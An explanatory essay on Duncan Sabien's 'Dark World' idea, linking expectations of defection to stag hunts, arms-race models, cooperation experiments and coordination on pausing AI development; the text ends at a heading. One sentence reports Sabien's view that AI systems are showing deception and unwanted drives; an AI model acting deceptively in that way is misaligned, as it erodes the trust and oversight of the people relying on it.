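# Dark World thinking: how the expectation that others will defect affects cooperation on AI risk

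## What the Dark World is and where the idea comes from

"Dark World" is Duncan Sabien's name for a social reality in which people expect harm or exploitation from one another and are mostly right. Its opposite is the light world, where people expect goodwill and mostly find it. Sabien, an essayist who used to teach at Center for Applied Rationality workshops, described both in his essay "Truth or Dare". He argues that each world is partly self-fulfilling. People who expect exploitation, he says, for example, put up defences that help to bring it about.

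The essay grew out of the party game, in which players take turns either answering an awkward question or performing a task set by the others. After someone asked Sabien for ideas, he dictated about forty on a drive home and posted the list on Facebook and Discord. Some were mild, such as drawing a self-portrait in one minute or singing a favourite song at full volume. Others asked players to rank everyone in the room, or to name the lowest price at which they would perform a sexual act on someone in the circle. Some readers asked when and where they could play, and one thought the game would make them feel more alive and closer to the others. Other readers recoiled. One saw almost every item as a demand for humiliation, and another could not think of anyone, even a spouse of many years, with whom they would be comfortable doing any of it.

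These were all acquaintances of Sabien's who liked his company enough to follow him online, and they had all looked at the same list. That led him to ask more broadly how two people can grow up on the same street, with the same teachers and similar family incomes, and come to know such different worlds. One knows a cold and dangerous world, the other a forgiving one, and each has plenty of evidence. Sabien rarely thinks that either has misjudged their own life. When he asks people why they consider the world unsafe, he writes, he always finds "an actually unsafe world".

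He posted the essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum, in honour of LessOnline, a festival for bloggers in Berkeley. *LessOnline 2025* (2025), the organisers' notice, gives the festival's dates as 30 May to 1 June. In a reply beneath the essay, Sabien mentions talks given there "this past weekend", so the essay dates from late May or early June 2025.

### Alexander's two therapists

Sabien built on an older essay, Scott Alexander's *Different Worlds* (2017), to which he repeatedly refers his readers. Alexander, a psychiatrist, begins by comparing himself with a colleague from his training. They had the same teachers, practised the same kinds of therapy and saw the same types of patient. Her patients identified her with their parents and broke down crying, while his calmly discussed their problems, even when he hinted that they might feel like screaming at him. Then a supervisor reviewed one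 of his sessions and remarked that he seemed uncomfortable with strong emotion, a discomfort he thought he had been hiding. Alexander had concluded from his patients' calm that therapies built around emotional drama mostly do not work, and he now had to wonder how much of that evidence he had produced himself.

One of Alexander's several explanations for such differences is that most social signals are ambiguous, and people interpret them according to what they already believe. A patient who takes slightly too much of a stimulant drug may complain that everyone at the office is rude in many small ways, and lowering the dose fixes the problem. At the opposite extreme from paranoia, people with Williams syndrome, a rare condition, cannot distrust anyone. Alexander thinks healthy people are spread out between these extremes, and that the suspicious ones see hostility wherever they go rather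 than starting out bitter or averse to risk. A reader who commented on *Different Worlds* had worked at a security checkpoint where a mechanical clicker chose people at random for extra screening. Most of those chosen shrugged and joked about their luck, but some members of minority groups were visibly upset and said that of course the guards had picked them. They were wrong about the clicker, though past treatment may have given them good reason to suspect it.

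People also differ in whom they spend time with. Alexander cites a figure of 46 per cent for the share of Americans who believe God created the earth recently, yet he could think of none among his hundred closest friends, colleagues and acquaintances, though he had never tried to avoid creationists. If he had drawn those hundred at random, the odds against finding none would be more than 10^26 to one. He suspects that some people end up with one abusive partner after another in a similarly unintended way, even when they ask a therapist to vet each new one. He also thinks some people bring out a particular kind of behaviour in whoever they meet, an effect he calls a "niceness field" or a "meanness field". He concludes that those who call humanity kind and those who call it treacherous are usually both reporting their own experience accurately.

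The idea was not entirely Alexander's. According to *Clueless World vs. Loser World*, a reply to his essay, Ben Hoffman had argued about a year earlier that separate social worlds exist side by side.

Alexander treats perception, the company people keep and their influence on others as separate causes. Sabien's main addition is to connect them in a loop, where each strengthens the next over time, and to ask how anyone gets out. Sabien also treats the light world as plainly the better place to live, whereas Alexander's worlds can differ in ways that make neither one better, such as whether people are dramatic or calm.

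### The loop, and how well he supports it

Sabien's mechanism runs in this order:

1. A person has an experience or two, good or bad.
2. The person concludes from them that this is how the world works.
3. The conclusion changes the person's behaviour. Fear makes people contract, and safety makes them more open and ambitious.
4. Other people respond to the changed behaviour, usually in kind.
5. People with similar expectations gather in separate social clusters, with few ties between them.
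6. Steep slopes form between the clusters, and moving from the dark side to the light becomes hard.

Sabien argues most carefully when explaining why people hold on to a conclusion once they reach it. The brain, he says, discards most of what reaches the senses and fills the gaps with what it expects. His grimmest example is a police officer who shoots someone holding a phone or a wallet and sincerely reports having seen a gun, though he allows that some officers simply lie. Because people also tend to look for confirmation, someone who needs twenty or thirty examples before believing something about human nature will find them for almost any belief. These premises are open to dispute, but psychologists can test them.

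Sabien mostly uses illustrations to show how other people respond. Part of that response is elicitation, in which expecting a behaviour from people draws it out of them. Sabien pictures friends who help each other move furniture and lose track of whose turn it is to buy dinner. Then one of them insists on paying for exactly the $23 of food he ate, and asks for petrol money and an hour's lost wages in return for a lift to the airport. The others now have a reason to keep accounts too. Sabien compares this friend to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes neighbouring proteins misfold. He lists several scholars who studied how gift-giving cultures die, including Marcel Mauss and David Graeber, but doesn't discuss their findings. The example is familiar, but it doesn't show how often one such friend changes how the whole group behaves.

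The separate clusters form through sorting, in which trusting and distrusting people end up in different circles. When someone comes across as anxious and difficult once too often, easy-going people stop inviting them. Drawing on his own life, Sabien says he has belonged to several groups with no unkind people at all, including his teenage friends and the international parkour scene of about 2006. A friend who worked as a therapist told him of clients who refused to believe that in some relationships nobody ever tries to hurt anybody. These stories are decent evidence that such circles exist and that outsiders find them hard to believe in. They are little evidence of how the members came together, which Sabien himself says happened by "luck or by filtering".

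The steep slopes are the most original part of Sabien's account and the least supported, as he offers no cases or data for them. Suppose a person in the Dark World sees a cousin thriving on trust and decides to try it. The people nearby have had no practice at being trusted, and some are predators whom the light world threw out and who can imitate trustworthiness well enough to fool anyone who has only glimpsed the real thing. The attempt fails, and the person becomes more convinced that others will defect. If Sabien is right, a failed attempt at trust is better evidence about a person's neighbours than about people in general, but someone who has only ever lived among those neighbours can't easily tell which they have learned about.

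He also has the impression that people fall into two groups with few in between, even after allowing for the fact that people with extreme views talk more. He had expected most people to be in the middle, but he knows far more people for whom eleven relationships out of twelve were abusive, or eleven out of twelve were lovely, than people with an even mixture. By his figures, about one person in five in America becomes a victim of rape, and about half of all victims are raped again. This shows that the danger is concentrated, but not that there are two groups. The same figures could come from a population in which risk varied smoothly, with most people near zero and fewer at each higher level, and without feedback of any kind. A commenter on the essay raised a further doubt by pointing out that a person may feel entirely secure at work, sure of being valued and able to say no to a manager,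 and yet believe that their friends merely put up with them. Zack Davis, in *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World*, suspects that groups differ mainly in how trustworthy their members were to begin with.

### Why positive thinking is no cure

Sabien devotes a scene of the essay to rejecting the advice to expect better things, which seems the obvious advice if expectations help to make the world. Rhonda Byrne's 2006 bestseller *The Secret* made that advice famous. Sabien admits that he has not read the book, and he is responding to what people around him took from it, which is that if you think positively and picture success, the universe will send good things back.

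Sabien's objection is partly moral, because the advice blames victims by implying that anyone whose life stays bad must have been doing the thinking wrong. He also argues that people cannot simply override beliefs formed over decades of hardship, and often should not try. Someone whose last six partners were rapists has good grounds for fearing the seventh, and Sabien thinks it wiser and kinder to tell such a person to watch for warning signs. The book kept its reputation because enough of its many followers happened to have good luck.

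Sabien says that his own recommendation is close to that of *The Secret*, done properly. He compares the difference between the two to the difference between knowing what a marathon is and being able to run one. A person who has learned distrust from thousands of small experiences needs a great many opposite experiences. Half-hearted help can do harm, because each failed attempt teaches the person to associate hope with disappointment, and people in the Dark World can risk only a few attempts.

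### Cooperation and defection

Some of the essay's vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which the result of each party's choice depends on what the others choose. Cooperating means doing one's part in a joint effort, and defecting means protecting or favouring oneself in a way that harms that effort. *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* gives the example of a housemate who never washes the dishes but enjoys a kitchen the others keep clean. If the others stop washing too, nobody is exploited, but everyone has a dirty kitchen. A rota with inspections would restore cooperation, but someone would have to do the inspecting.

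Whether it makes sense to cooperate depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the usual story, two suspects are held in separate cells, and each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, but if both inform, both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. In a stag hunt, each player does best to cooperate if the others will, and to defect if they won't. Catching a stag takes the whole party, while anyone can catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter who waits for the stag gets nothing if a companion leaves to catch a rabbit.

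Expectations matter much more in the stag hunt than in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a player who comes to trust the other more still gains by defecting. A stag hunter who comes to trust the others more has a reason to switch from the rabbit to the stag. Doubt is enough to make someone choose the rabbit, even without greed. Sabien works through a five-player hunt largely to win sympathy for those who choose the rabbit, and his thesis is most plausible in real situations that resemble a stag hunt.

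### What Dark World thinking leaves out

Dark World thinking is pessimism about how other people will act. Unlike expecting a harvest to fail or an illness to return, it can affect the outcome, because people notice how others treat them.

It also differs from caution, as one of Sabien's stories shows. When he was about nineteen and teaching martial arts, he asked the parents of a pupil of about thirteen whether he could take the boy to see an acrobatics troupe two and a half hours away. They thought it over and agreed. On the morning of the trip, they told their son to keep his phone on and to use his tae kwon do if Sabien tried anything. They took the risk of abuse seriously and prepared him for it, but they still let him go. In the Dark World, the mere possibility of abuse would have been enough for them to refuse.

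A high P(doom) is also distinct from Dark World thinking. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of control, and it can rest largely on beliefs about machines. Sabien, for example, writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI. He says that events are bearing out the institute's predictions of deception and unwanted drives in AI systems, yet he champions trust between people. Conversely, an executive may think that AI is quite safe but that every competitor is a liar. Some people have a high P(doom) partly because they expect developers to race whatever anyone says, and that part of their estimate could be Dark World thinking because it is about people.

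### From friendship to AI

Sabien writes about friendship, parenting and discussion norms. He does not apply the Dark World to AI in the essay, so using the idea that way goes beyond his argument.

Many people who fear advanced AI want a pause, an agreed halt or slowdown in the development of more capable systems. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, and may reduce the danger very little if they carry on. Its decision therefore depends partly on what its leaders expect rivals to do, and governments have the same problem with one another. Leaders who expect cheating will prepare for it by buying more computing power and keeping their plans secret. Rivals who see these preparations cannot easily tell whether they are meant for self-protection or for winning. The belief that nobody would honour a pause could therefore help cause it to fail.

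Only part of Sabien's account applies readily to companies and states. Sorting matters a great deal among friends, and Sabien imagines someone from the light world hearing about a person of ill intent and asking, baffled, whether you can't just leave or send them away. A company cannot send its competitors away, and a state cannot choose which other states exist. Elicitation applies more easily to companies and states, as does the habit of interpreting ambiguous conduct based on old suspicions.

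The stakes are different too. Sabien recommends gambles with perhaps a nine in ten chance of a very good result and a one in ten chance of a disaster the gambler can absorb, and he tells readers who couldn't absorb it not to take the gamble. This gives little guidance to someone with a high P(doom), who may see both a pause that a rival secretly breaks and no pause at all as losses that nobody could absorb.

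## How the expectation of defection decides what people do

In Sabien's stag hunt, Alexis, Blake, Cameron, Dallas and Elliott start with 15, 12, 9, 7 and 5 units of supplies. Hunting rabbit uses 2 units and always returns 3, for a gain of 1. Hunting stag uses 5 and returns 10, for a gain of 5, but only if all five players choose it. If anyone hunts rabbit instead, the stag escapes and everyone who hunted it loses 5 units.

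Suppose a player thinks all four others will hunt stag with probability p. The player then gains 10p − 5 on average by hunting stag and 1 by hunting rabbit, so stag is the better choice when p is above 0.6. The value 0.6 is the player's belief threshold, the probability of others cooperating above which it is better to cooperate.

The player needs a 60 per cent chance that all four companions will turn up. If they decide independently, each must be about 88 per cent likely to do so, because 0.88 to the fourth power is about 0.6. Someone who thinks each companion is 80 per cent likely to turn up gives the hunt only a 41 per cent chance and should take the rabbit. In a party of ten, the required figure for each companion rises to about 94 per cent. Real companions seldom decide independently, and a group that has talked the hunt over may well turn up or stay away together, so the player needs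 less confidence in each one.

### Why the poorest hunter needs more assurance

The calculation so far assumes that losing a unit is as bad as gaining one is good. That is reasonable for Alexis, who would still have 10 units after a failed hunt, but not for Elliott, who would have none, and so could not get even a rabbit, which takes 2 units.

Suppose Elliott could otherwise count on ten more days of hunting rabbit. A successful stag hunt followed by ten rabbits would leave Elliott with 20 units, while a rabbit today and ten more afterwards would leave 16. A failed stag hunt would leave Elliott with nothing, permanently. Elliott's threshold for hunting stag is therefore 16/20, or 0.8, which requires trusting each of the others at about 0.95. Even if Alexis and Elliott both trust each of the others at 0.9, Alexis should hunt stag and Elliott should hunt rabbit.

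Sabien stresses that people have many reasons for choosing rabbit. Blake may have missed the message, may doubt that there is a stag at all, or may know that someone else is about to drop out. Perhaps Blake had objections but couldn't raise them because Alexis was pushing so hard. Less innocently, Blake may want to overtake Alexis, since hunting rabbit alone would leave Blake with 13 units while Alexis fell to 10. The others see only that Blake chose rabbit, and if they already expect people to defect, they will probably assume the worst explanation. Sabien adds that choosing rabbit isn't defection if the group only assumed it had an agreement.

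He suggests that Alexis promise to cover Dallas's and Elliott's losses if the hunt fails. Those two would then risk only the rabbit they might have caught, so they would need only a 20 per cent chance of success. But if the hunt failed, Alexis would lose 5 units on the hunt and pay out 10 more, which is everything Alexis has.

### When trust makes no difference

For two players, the same reasoning gives a belief threshold of A/(A + B). Here A is what a player loses by cooperating instead of defecting when the other defects, and B is what the player gains by cooperating instead of defecting when the other cooperates. In Sabien's hunt, if we treat the other four as a single partner, A is 6 and B is 4, so the threshold is again 0.6.

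In a prisoner's dilemma B is negative, so a self-interested player has no reason to cooperate in a single round, however much they trust the other player. Distrust can therefore determine whether the parties keep a pause in AI development only if they would rather keep it than break it when the others keep it.

In stag hunts, people do respond to the threshold. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) had students play sixteen two-person stag hunts in each of fifteen rounds, with a new partner every round. Players always earned 90 points each if both chose stag and 60 each if both chose the safe option. The games differed in the payoffs when the two players made different choices. In the easiest game, stag was the better choice if the partner had more than a 0.24 chance of choosing it, and by the last round 97 per cent chose stag.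 In the hardest game, the threshold was 0.91 and 9 per cent chose stag. In the first round the figures had been 84 and 40 per cent, so experience made people more sensitive to the risk of being let down. By the end, people behaved much the same in sessions that used a payment method designed to remove the effect of risk aversion.

The threshold did not fully determine what players chose. In one game with a threshold of about 0.43, more than 90 per cent of the players in one session came to choose stag, while fewer than 20 per cent did in another session with the same payoffs and rules. The results of eight earlier experiments, with 970 participants, varied even more widely. Across the games in which a player needed at least even odds of cooperation, the share choosing stag by the eighth round ranged from none to 90 per cent. Two groups with the same payoffs can settle into opposite habits,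 much as Sabien's neighbours on the same street do.

### How one committed defector can be enough

A group can also end up defecting when almost nobody in it wants to. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show how this can happen with a model of two governments that decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Nearly all governments in the model would most like neither side to build. If only one builds, it gets a small advantage, μ, and the other suffers a large loss, d. Building has a cost, c, which differs between governments, and each knows only its own.

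If a government puts the chance that its rival will build at p, it does better to build whenever its cost c is less than pd + (1 − p)μ. A few governments, the committed defectors, have a cost below μ and build regardless of what they expect their rival to do. The others are playing a stag hunt.

An example with invented numbers shows how the fear spreads. Let the loss from being caught unarmed be 100, let the advantage of arming alone be 0.8, and let governments' costs of building be spread evenly from 0 to 80. One government in a hundred will then build no matter what. Faced with a 1 per cent chance of an armed rival, a government does better to build if its cost is below about 1.8, and 2.2 per cent of governments have costs that low. Every government can work this out, so each now faces a 2.2 per cent chance of an armed rival. That raises the share that would build to 3.8 per cent, and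 the next step raises it to 5.7 per cent. At the fifteenth step it reaches 100 per cent. The governments reason through all these steps before anyone has built anything. Both then build, each having correctly predicted that the other would, although ninety-nine in a hundred would have preferred that neither did.

Fear spreads this way only if, at every level of cost, enough governments have lower costs to make arming worthwhile. If F(c) is the share of governments with a cost below c, then F(c) × d must be at least c throughout the range. An even spread of costs meets this condition. If nearly every government had a cost close to 50, the fear would stop spreading at once, because a 1 or 2 per cent risk of losing 100 does not justify a cost of 50. The fear also cannot spread if one side's cost is public knowledge. There is no such cascade in an earlier model by Andrew Kydd, where every state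 is either greedy or peaceful, and the peaceful states stay unarmed as long as greedy ones are rare.

Baliga and Sjöström also assume that even the most reluctant government would rather arm than face an armed rival without weapons, which leaves out any government that would refuse to arm on principle. And real officials are unlikely to reason through fifteen steps. The model is best read as showing that people who are unsure enough about one another can all come to expect defection, even when there is very little actual ill will among them.

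### What talk can and cannot fix

Suppose each of the two governments can make a non-binding announcement, without penalty, before it chooses. Every government wants its rival unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so even the most aggressive has a reason to sound peaceful. If they all make the same announcement, neither government learns what the other plans to do.

Baliga and Sjöström found a pattern of talk that works anyway, and no government can gain by departing from it. Governments with fairly low costs of building weapons, which care most about matching their rival, say they are hawks. The great majority, with higher costs, say they are doves. So do the most aggressive governments, which hope to catch a trusting rival unarmed. When both governments say they are hawks, neither builds, because each has learned that the other is not one of the most aggressive. When one says hawk and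 the other says dove, both build. When both say dove, the sincere ones hold back and the aggressive ones build.

The fear could spread only because there were governments at every level of arming cost, each alarmed by those just below it. When two governments both declare themselves doves, each knows that the other is not one of the fairly tough governments, so the fear no longer spreads from one level to the next. A sincere dove has only the rare aggressive government to worry about, and can accept that risk. If committed defectors are rare enough, talk lowers the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

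Sincere doves are still sometimes cheated. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this is unavoidable, because any pattern of talk that sometimes prevents an arms race also lets aggressive governments sometimes arm against peaceful ones. Their example of an insincere dove is Hitler, who signed an agreement in 1935 limiting the German navy to 35 per cent of the size of the British navy and had no intention of keeping it.

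Talk does not always help, even where it could. The model also allows an outcome in which both sides ignore what the other says, and are right to, because neither says anything informative. People who regard negotiation as empty words may be describing that outcome accurately, but it is not the only one possible. When both sides know they are in a prisoner's dilemma, however, talk of this kind is useless, because each would defect even if it believed everything the other said.

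Laboratory experiments suggest that communication helps people cooperate, at least in pairs. *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), describes a two-person stag hunt that Russell Cooper and colleagues ran in 1992. Players earned 1,000 points each if both took the risky option, nothing for taking it alone, and 800 for playing safe. The threshold was therefore 0.8, meaning that the risky option had the higher expected payoff only if the other player was more than 80% likely to take it too. Without communication, pairs regularly failed to reach the better outcome. Many still failed when one player could send a message, but letting both send one eliminated the failures. These players knew each other's payoffs, so they only had to reassure each other about what they would do, whereas governments and companies also have to work out what the other side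 wants.

### Groups that slide to the bottom

Larger groups have had much more trouble. In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), people in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a number from 1 to 7, representing their effort. Each person's pay rose by 20 cents for each step up in the lowest number anyone in the group chose, and fell by 10 cents for each step up in their own number. Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A person who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

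Greed is no reason to choose 1 in this game, because a player who chooses 1 while everyone else chooses 7 earns $0.70 instead of $1.30. The only reason to choose a low number is the expectation that someone else will. Yet within ten rounds the lowest choice in every group was 1, the worst outcome for pay, and most people were choosing it.

The threshold helps to explain why. If we consider only the numbers 7 and 1, 7 is the better choice when the chance that everyone else picks it is above one half. With one partner, a player must be more than 50% sure that the partner will pick 7. With fifteen others who choose independently, the player must be more than about 95% sure of each. Pairs who stayed together from round to round reached the best outcome, as this would predict. Players who got a new partner each round did not, although their threshold was the same, so a shared history seems to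 have mattered as well.

Van Huyck and his colleagues also tried removing the penalty for choosing a number higher than the lowest in the group. Choosing 7 then carried no risk, and people soon did so, and four of the six sessions reached the best outcome. When the penalty returned for five more rounds, cooperation collapsed as before. Seeing others cooperate without risk apparently gave people little reason to trust them once the risk returned.

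Several other teams found the same decline in groups of 6 to 14. But Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) point out that the original conclusion rested on seven independent observations, because group members influence one another and each group therefore counts only once. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that failure to coordinate is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Groups did better when experimenters raised the reward for full cooperation, lowered the cost of effort, or let people explore over more rounds and in smaller steps. The first two changes lower the belief threshold, and the others reduce what people lose by testing others' intentions.

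Relationships seem to matter too. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022), in *Measuring “Group Cohesion” to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships*, found that close-knit groups were very likely to reach the better outcomes in games of this type, and their preregistered replication gave the same result. Experiments with strangers may therefore be a poor guide to how friends behave, though perhaps a better guide to how rival firms do.

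### Willing to cooperate, but a little less than the others

If people cared only about their own earnings, their expectations of others should not affect what they do in a prisoner's dilemma, but most people care about more than that. In a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for a group, members decide how much of their money to put into a common pool, and the experimenter increases the pool and divides it equally. If four people play and the experimenter doubles the pool, each dollar paid in returns 50 cents to the person who paid it, so a selfish player gives nothing. People usually give a fair amount at first, then less from round to round.

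The natural explanation is that people start out hopeful and grow cynical. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested this by measuring preferences and beliefs separately. In one part of the experiment, they measured how much each participant wanted to contribute depending on what others contributed. In another, participants played the game repeatedly and stated what they expected the others to give. The researchers then used both sets of answers to simulate how contributions would change over time.

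Many participants were conditional cooperators, people who give more when others give more. But they typically wanted to give a little less than the others did, and the simulations showed that this alone could cause the decline. Suppose everyone wants to give 80 per cent of what they expect the others to give, and expects the others to give what they gave last time. A group that starts at $10 each will give $8 each in the next round, then $6.40, and about $1 after ten rounds. Expectations also fall, but only in response to the falling contributions.

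So cooperation can decay even when nobody is unduly cynical. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that a group will tend to end up with nobody contributing even though most members are not selfish. Someone who joined in the last round would see only free riders and could easily draw the Dark World conclusion about human nature. That person would correctly predict the group's behavior but misunderstand the reason for it.

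### Do beliefs cause the choice?

In experiments, people who expect others to cooperate are much more likely to cooperate themselves. *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) combined 34 studies with 4,932 participants and found a correlation of 0.63 between people's expectations of others and their own behaviour. That is very high for research on social behaviour, though it varied a lot between studies. In all the games analysed, defecting paid better than cooperating.

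The participants had also taken tests of how much weight they gave to other people's outcomes, usually by dividing points between themselves and a stranger. Even selfish people tended to cooperate more when they expected their partner to cooperate. The correlation between expectation and cooperation was 0.58 for them and 0.68 for people who cared more about others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many people evidently don't want to take advantage of someone who is doing their part. They value cooperating with a cooperator more than the cash payoff reflects, so a game that is a prisoner's dilemma in cash may feel to them like a stag hunt.

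The correlation doesn't show that the expectation came first. People who have just defected may say they expected others to defect because it makes them look better. Or they may assume that others resemble them, so that a selfish person both defects and expects defection. Pletzer and colleagues respond to the first possibility by citing an earlier analysis of 104 studies, which found the same correlation whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice. If people were making excuses, the correlation should have been stronger when researchers asked afterwards. But this is little evidence against the second possibility, since a selfish person can assume that everyone else is selfish before the game begins.

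The data suggest that expectations help explain cooperation beyond what character explains. People who cared more about others cooperated more, and the researchers estimate that their more hopeful expectations account for a little under two fifths of that link. However, the estimate assumes that expectations influence choices, so it cannot prove that they do.

Experiments that change the situation are better evidence than correlations. Fischbacher and Gächter recorded how each person's contribution depended on what others gave. Because this compares the same person with generous and stingy companions, differences in character cannot explain why that person gives more to the generous. When Dal Bó and colleagues raised the belief threshold for the same players, far fewer took the risk, as one would expect if they were acting on doubts about their partners. Pletzer and colleagues also cite experiments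 in which manipulating trust directly increased cooperation. One of these, by Christophe Boone and colleagues, found the effect only among people who cared about others' outcomes, although in the combined data selfish people's choices tracked their expectations almost as closely as other people's did. It is therefore reasonable to believe that expecting defection causes people to defect, but that the effect is smaller than a correlation of 0.63 would suggest, because some of those who expected defection would have defected anyway.

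## How a cynical belief survives contrary evidence

In most of the laboratory games, players saw the result after every round, so anyone who expected too little of the others soon found out. Outside the laboratory, people have to decide for themselves whether a remark was an insult or a favour came with conditions. Someone who already expects hostility may overlook friendly behaviour, or notice it but mistake it for something worse.

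Sabien illustrates the first step, selective attention, with rough numbers. A slice of life might contain ten thousand things to notice, and the mind can hold perhaps a dozen. If only one in twenty were unkind, that would still be 500, enough to fill the dozen places forty times over without the person imagining anything. Sabien adds that noticing improves with practice, so someone who has learned to spot slights will keep getting better at it.

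In principle, people can correct for selective attention by counting the kind acts they meet as well as the unkind ones. Counting doesn't help with the second step, hostile interpretation, because people must first interpret each act as kind or unkind.

### The quarrel with Mitchell

Sabien's main example is his own online quarrel with a man he calls Mitchell. Only Sabien's account is available, and he reconstructed the public part from memory. Mitchell had said something harsh about a friend of Sabien's. Sabien expressed surprise, clumsily, he admits, and Mitchell swore at him. When Sabien wrote to him privately, Mitchell replied that Sabien had tried the same kind of manipulation years before and had recently unblocked him only to use him. Sabien says he had unblocked Mitchell because he admired something Mitchell had done. He lost his temper and blocked Mitchell again.

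Afterwards Sabien looked up their earlier quarrel and found that Mitchell had been strangely hostile then too. He concluded that Mitchell was sure of Sabien's bad intentions this time because he had been sure of them the time before, and so on back through the years, although each incident was ambiguous.

Invented figures can illustrate the effect of this reasoning. Suppose Mitchell began 60 per cent sure that Sabien was hostile, and then had three awkward exchanges with him that were as likely to come from a friend as from an enemy. Those exchanges are no evidence either way, so he should still be 60 per cent sure. If he instead reads each one as a plain insult, which hostile people deliver four times as often as friendly people do, he will be 86 per cent sure after the first, 96 per cent after the second and 99 per cent after the third. He has counted his own suspicious reading of the exchanges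 as new evidence that Sabien is hostile.

Mitchell might tell the story differently. Sabien had once blocked him and was now challenging him in public and pursuing him in private, which isn't obviously friendly. Sabien was also already angry with Mitchell when he reread the old quarrel and found it confirmed his opinion. During that quarrel, Sabien had told Mitchell that people were writing to ask what Mitchell's problem was, but people who write privately to Sabien are likely to be on his side. Either man could have been making the mistake Sabien describes.

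### Experiments on hostile interpretation

Hostile attribution bias is the tendency to see hostility in ambiguous acts. Psychologists have studied it mostly in children. In an early experiment, *Social Cognition and Children's Aggressive Behavior* (1980), Kenneth Dodge had boys work on a puzzle for a prize, then let them learn that another boy had spoiled the puzzle. Some had reason to think he did it on purpose, some had reason to think it was an accident, and some couldn't tell. Aggressive and non-aggressive boys reacted alike when the intention was clear. When it was unclear, the aggressive boys reacted as if the damage were deliberate, and the others reacted as if it were an accident.

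Children who see hostile intent in others tend to behave more aggressively, but the correlation is modest. *Hostile Attribution of Intent and Aggressive Behavior* (Orobio de Castro et al., 2002) combined 41 studies of about 6,000 children and found a correlation of 0.17. *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef et al., 2019) combined 111 studies of more than 29,000 children and found a standardised difference of 0.33, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.16. The results varied widely between studies, and the link was stronger in situations that engaged the children's emotions.

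With a correlation of that size, hostile interpretation accounts for only about 3 per cent of the differences in aggression between children, and many children show one without the other. The research also measures how children interpret single incidents, so it provides little evidence about how long a general belief about other people lasts. Dodge's experiment is more useful here because it shows that aggressive boys could recognise an accident when the signs were clear, so better evidence might have changed their minds.

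### Looking for a test

Sabien objects less to Mitchell's suspicion than to his failure to check it. He recommends what he calls "split-and-commit", keeping at least two explanations in mind and not acting as though any of them were established. Mitchell could have considered that Sabien was hostile, but also that Sabien was clumsy or used to different manners. He could then have looked for an action that would have a different result in each case.

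Many obvious checks fail this requirement. If Mitchell had asked Sabien whether he meant to be rude, Sabien would have said no whether he was hostile or friendly. Mitchell would have learned more by showing the exchange, with the names removed, to someone who knew neither of them.

Sabien quotes a story about a much more drastic test. Someone Scott Alexander was dating deliberately put him in a position where he could have abused them, to see what he would do, and told him about it months later. This was a better test than asking him, because an abuser might well have acted differently. Alexander was offended that anyone had thought it necessary. Such tests can damage the relationship they are meant to make safe, which may be one reason suspicious people seldom try them on people they hope to keep in their lives.

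### The memetic trap

Testing a belief doesn't help someone who has an explanation ready for every result. Sabien calls a set of ideas that supplies such explanations a "memetic trap". His first example is a form of Christianity in which believers can take any evidence against God as a test of faith or a trick of Satan's. He thinks cynicism can work the same way. A cynic can dismiss any act of kindness that would normally ease suspicion, because a clever manipulator would do the same thing. Trying to prove one's good intentions makes the suspicion worse, since a manipulator would try too.

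Someone who thinks "they're only being nice out of pity" doesn't suspect malice, but can dismiss friendliness as thoroughly as someone who suspects fraud. Sabien also points out that a single betrayal can undo years of growing trust, because the betrayed person then reinterprets all the earlier kindness as preparation for it.

A group can become more cynical even if none of its remaining members change their minds. Sabien observes that when an argument persuades some Christians to give up their faith, those who stay are, on average, harder to persuade. If people who learn to trust similarly leave a cynical group, newcomers will meet only the members who have not been persuaded.

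### Strong beliefs and self-sealing beliefs

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, can distinguish a merely strong belief from a self-sealing one, whose holder reads every possible observation as consistent with it. Under the rule, how strongly an action counts as evidence that someone is a cooperator or a defector depends on how much more often one would take that action than the other.

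Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that a new colleague is hostile, which is odds of 9 to 1. You think friendly people would do a certain kind act 80 per cent of the time, given the chance, and hostile people 20 per cent. If the colleague does it, you should divide the odds of hostility by four, because a friendly person is four times as likely to do it. The odds fall to 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent. A second kind act lowers the probability to 36 per cent, and a third to about 12 per cent.

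Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that a colleague is hostile, and you think hostile people act kindly just as often as friendly people do, in order to win your trust. Then you have no reason to change your estimate, however many times the colleague is kind.

The starting figure matters much less than how kindly someone expects hostile people to act compared with friendly ones. A person who is 99 per cent sure of hostility, but accepts the first set of estimates, will think it less likely than not after four kind acts. If they were only 60 per cent sure, but thought hostile people always acted just as kindly as friendly ones, they would stay at 60 per cent however many kind acts they saw. Many cynics are probably somewhere in between. Someone who thought hostile people would do the kind act 70 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for friendly people, would need to see 17 kind acts to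 go from 90 per cent to below a half. That belief is slow to change, but it isn't self-sealing. One way to find out which sort of belief someone has is to ask what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

The rule also shows that cynics are inconsistent when, as is common, they count coldness as evidence of hostility but don't count warmth as evidence against it. Under the first set of estimates, if your colleague has the chance to do the kind act and doesn't, you should become 97 per cent sure of hostility. But if you think hostile and friendly people do it equally often, you must also think they fail to do it equally often, so a failure should leave you at 90 per cent too. Someone who counts only the coldness will grow more certain of hostility with every disappointment and never less certain, whatever their colleagues are like.

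### Dulles and the Soviet Union

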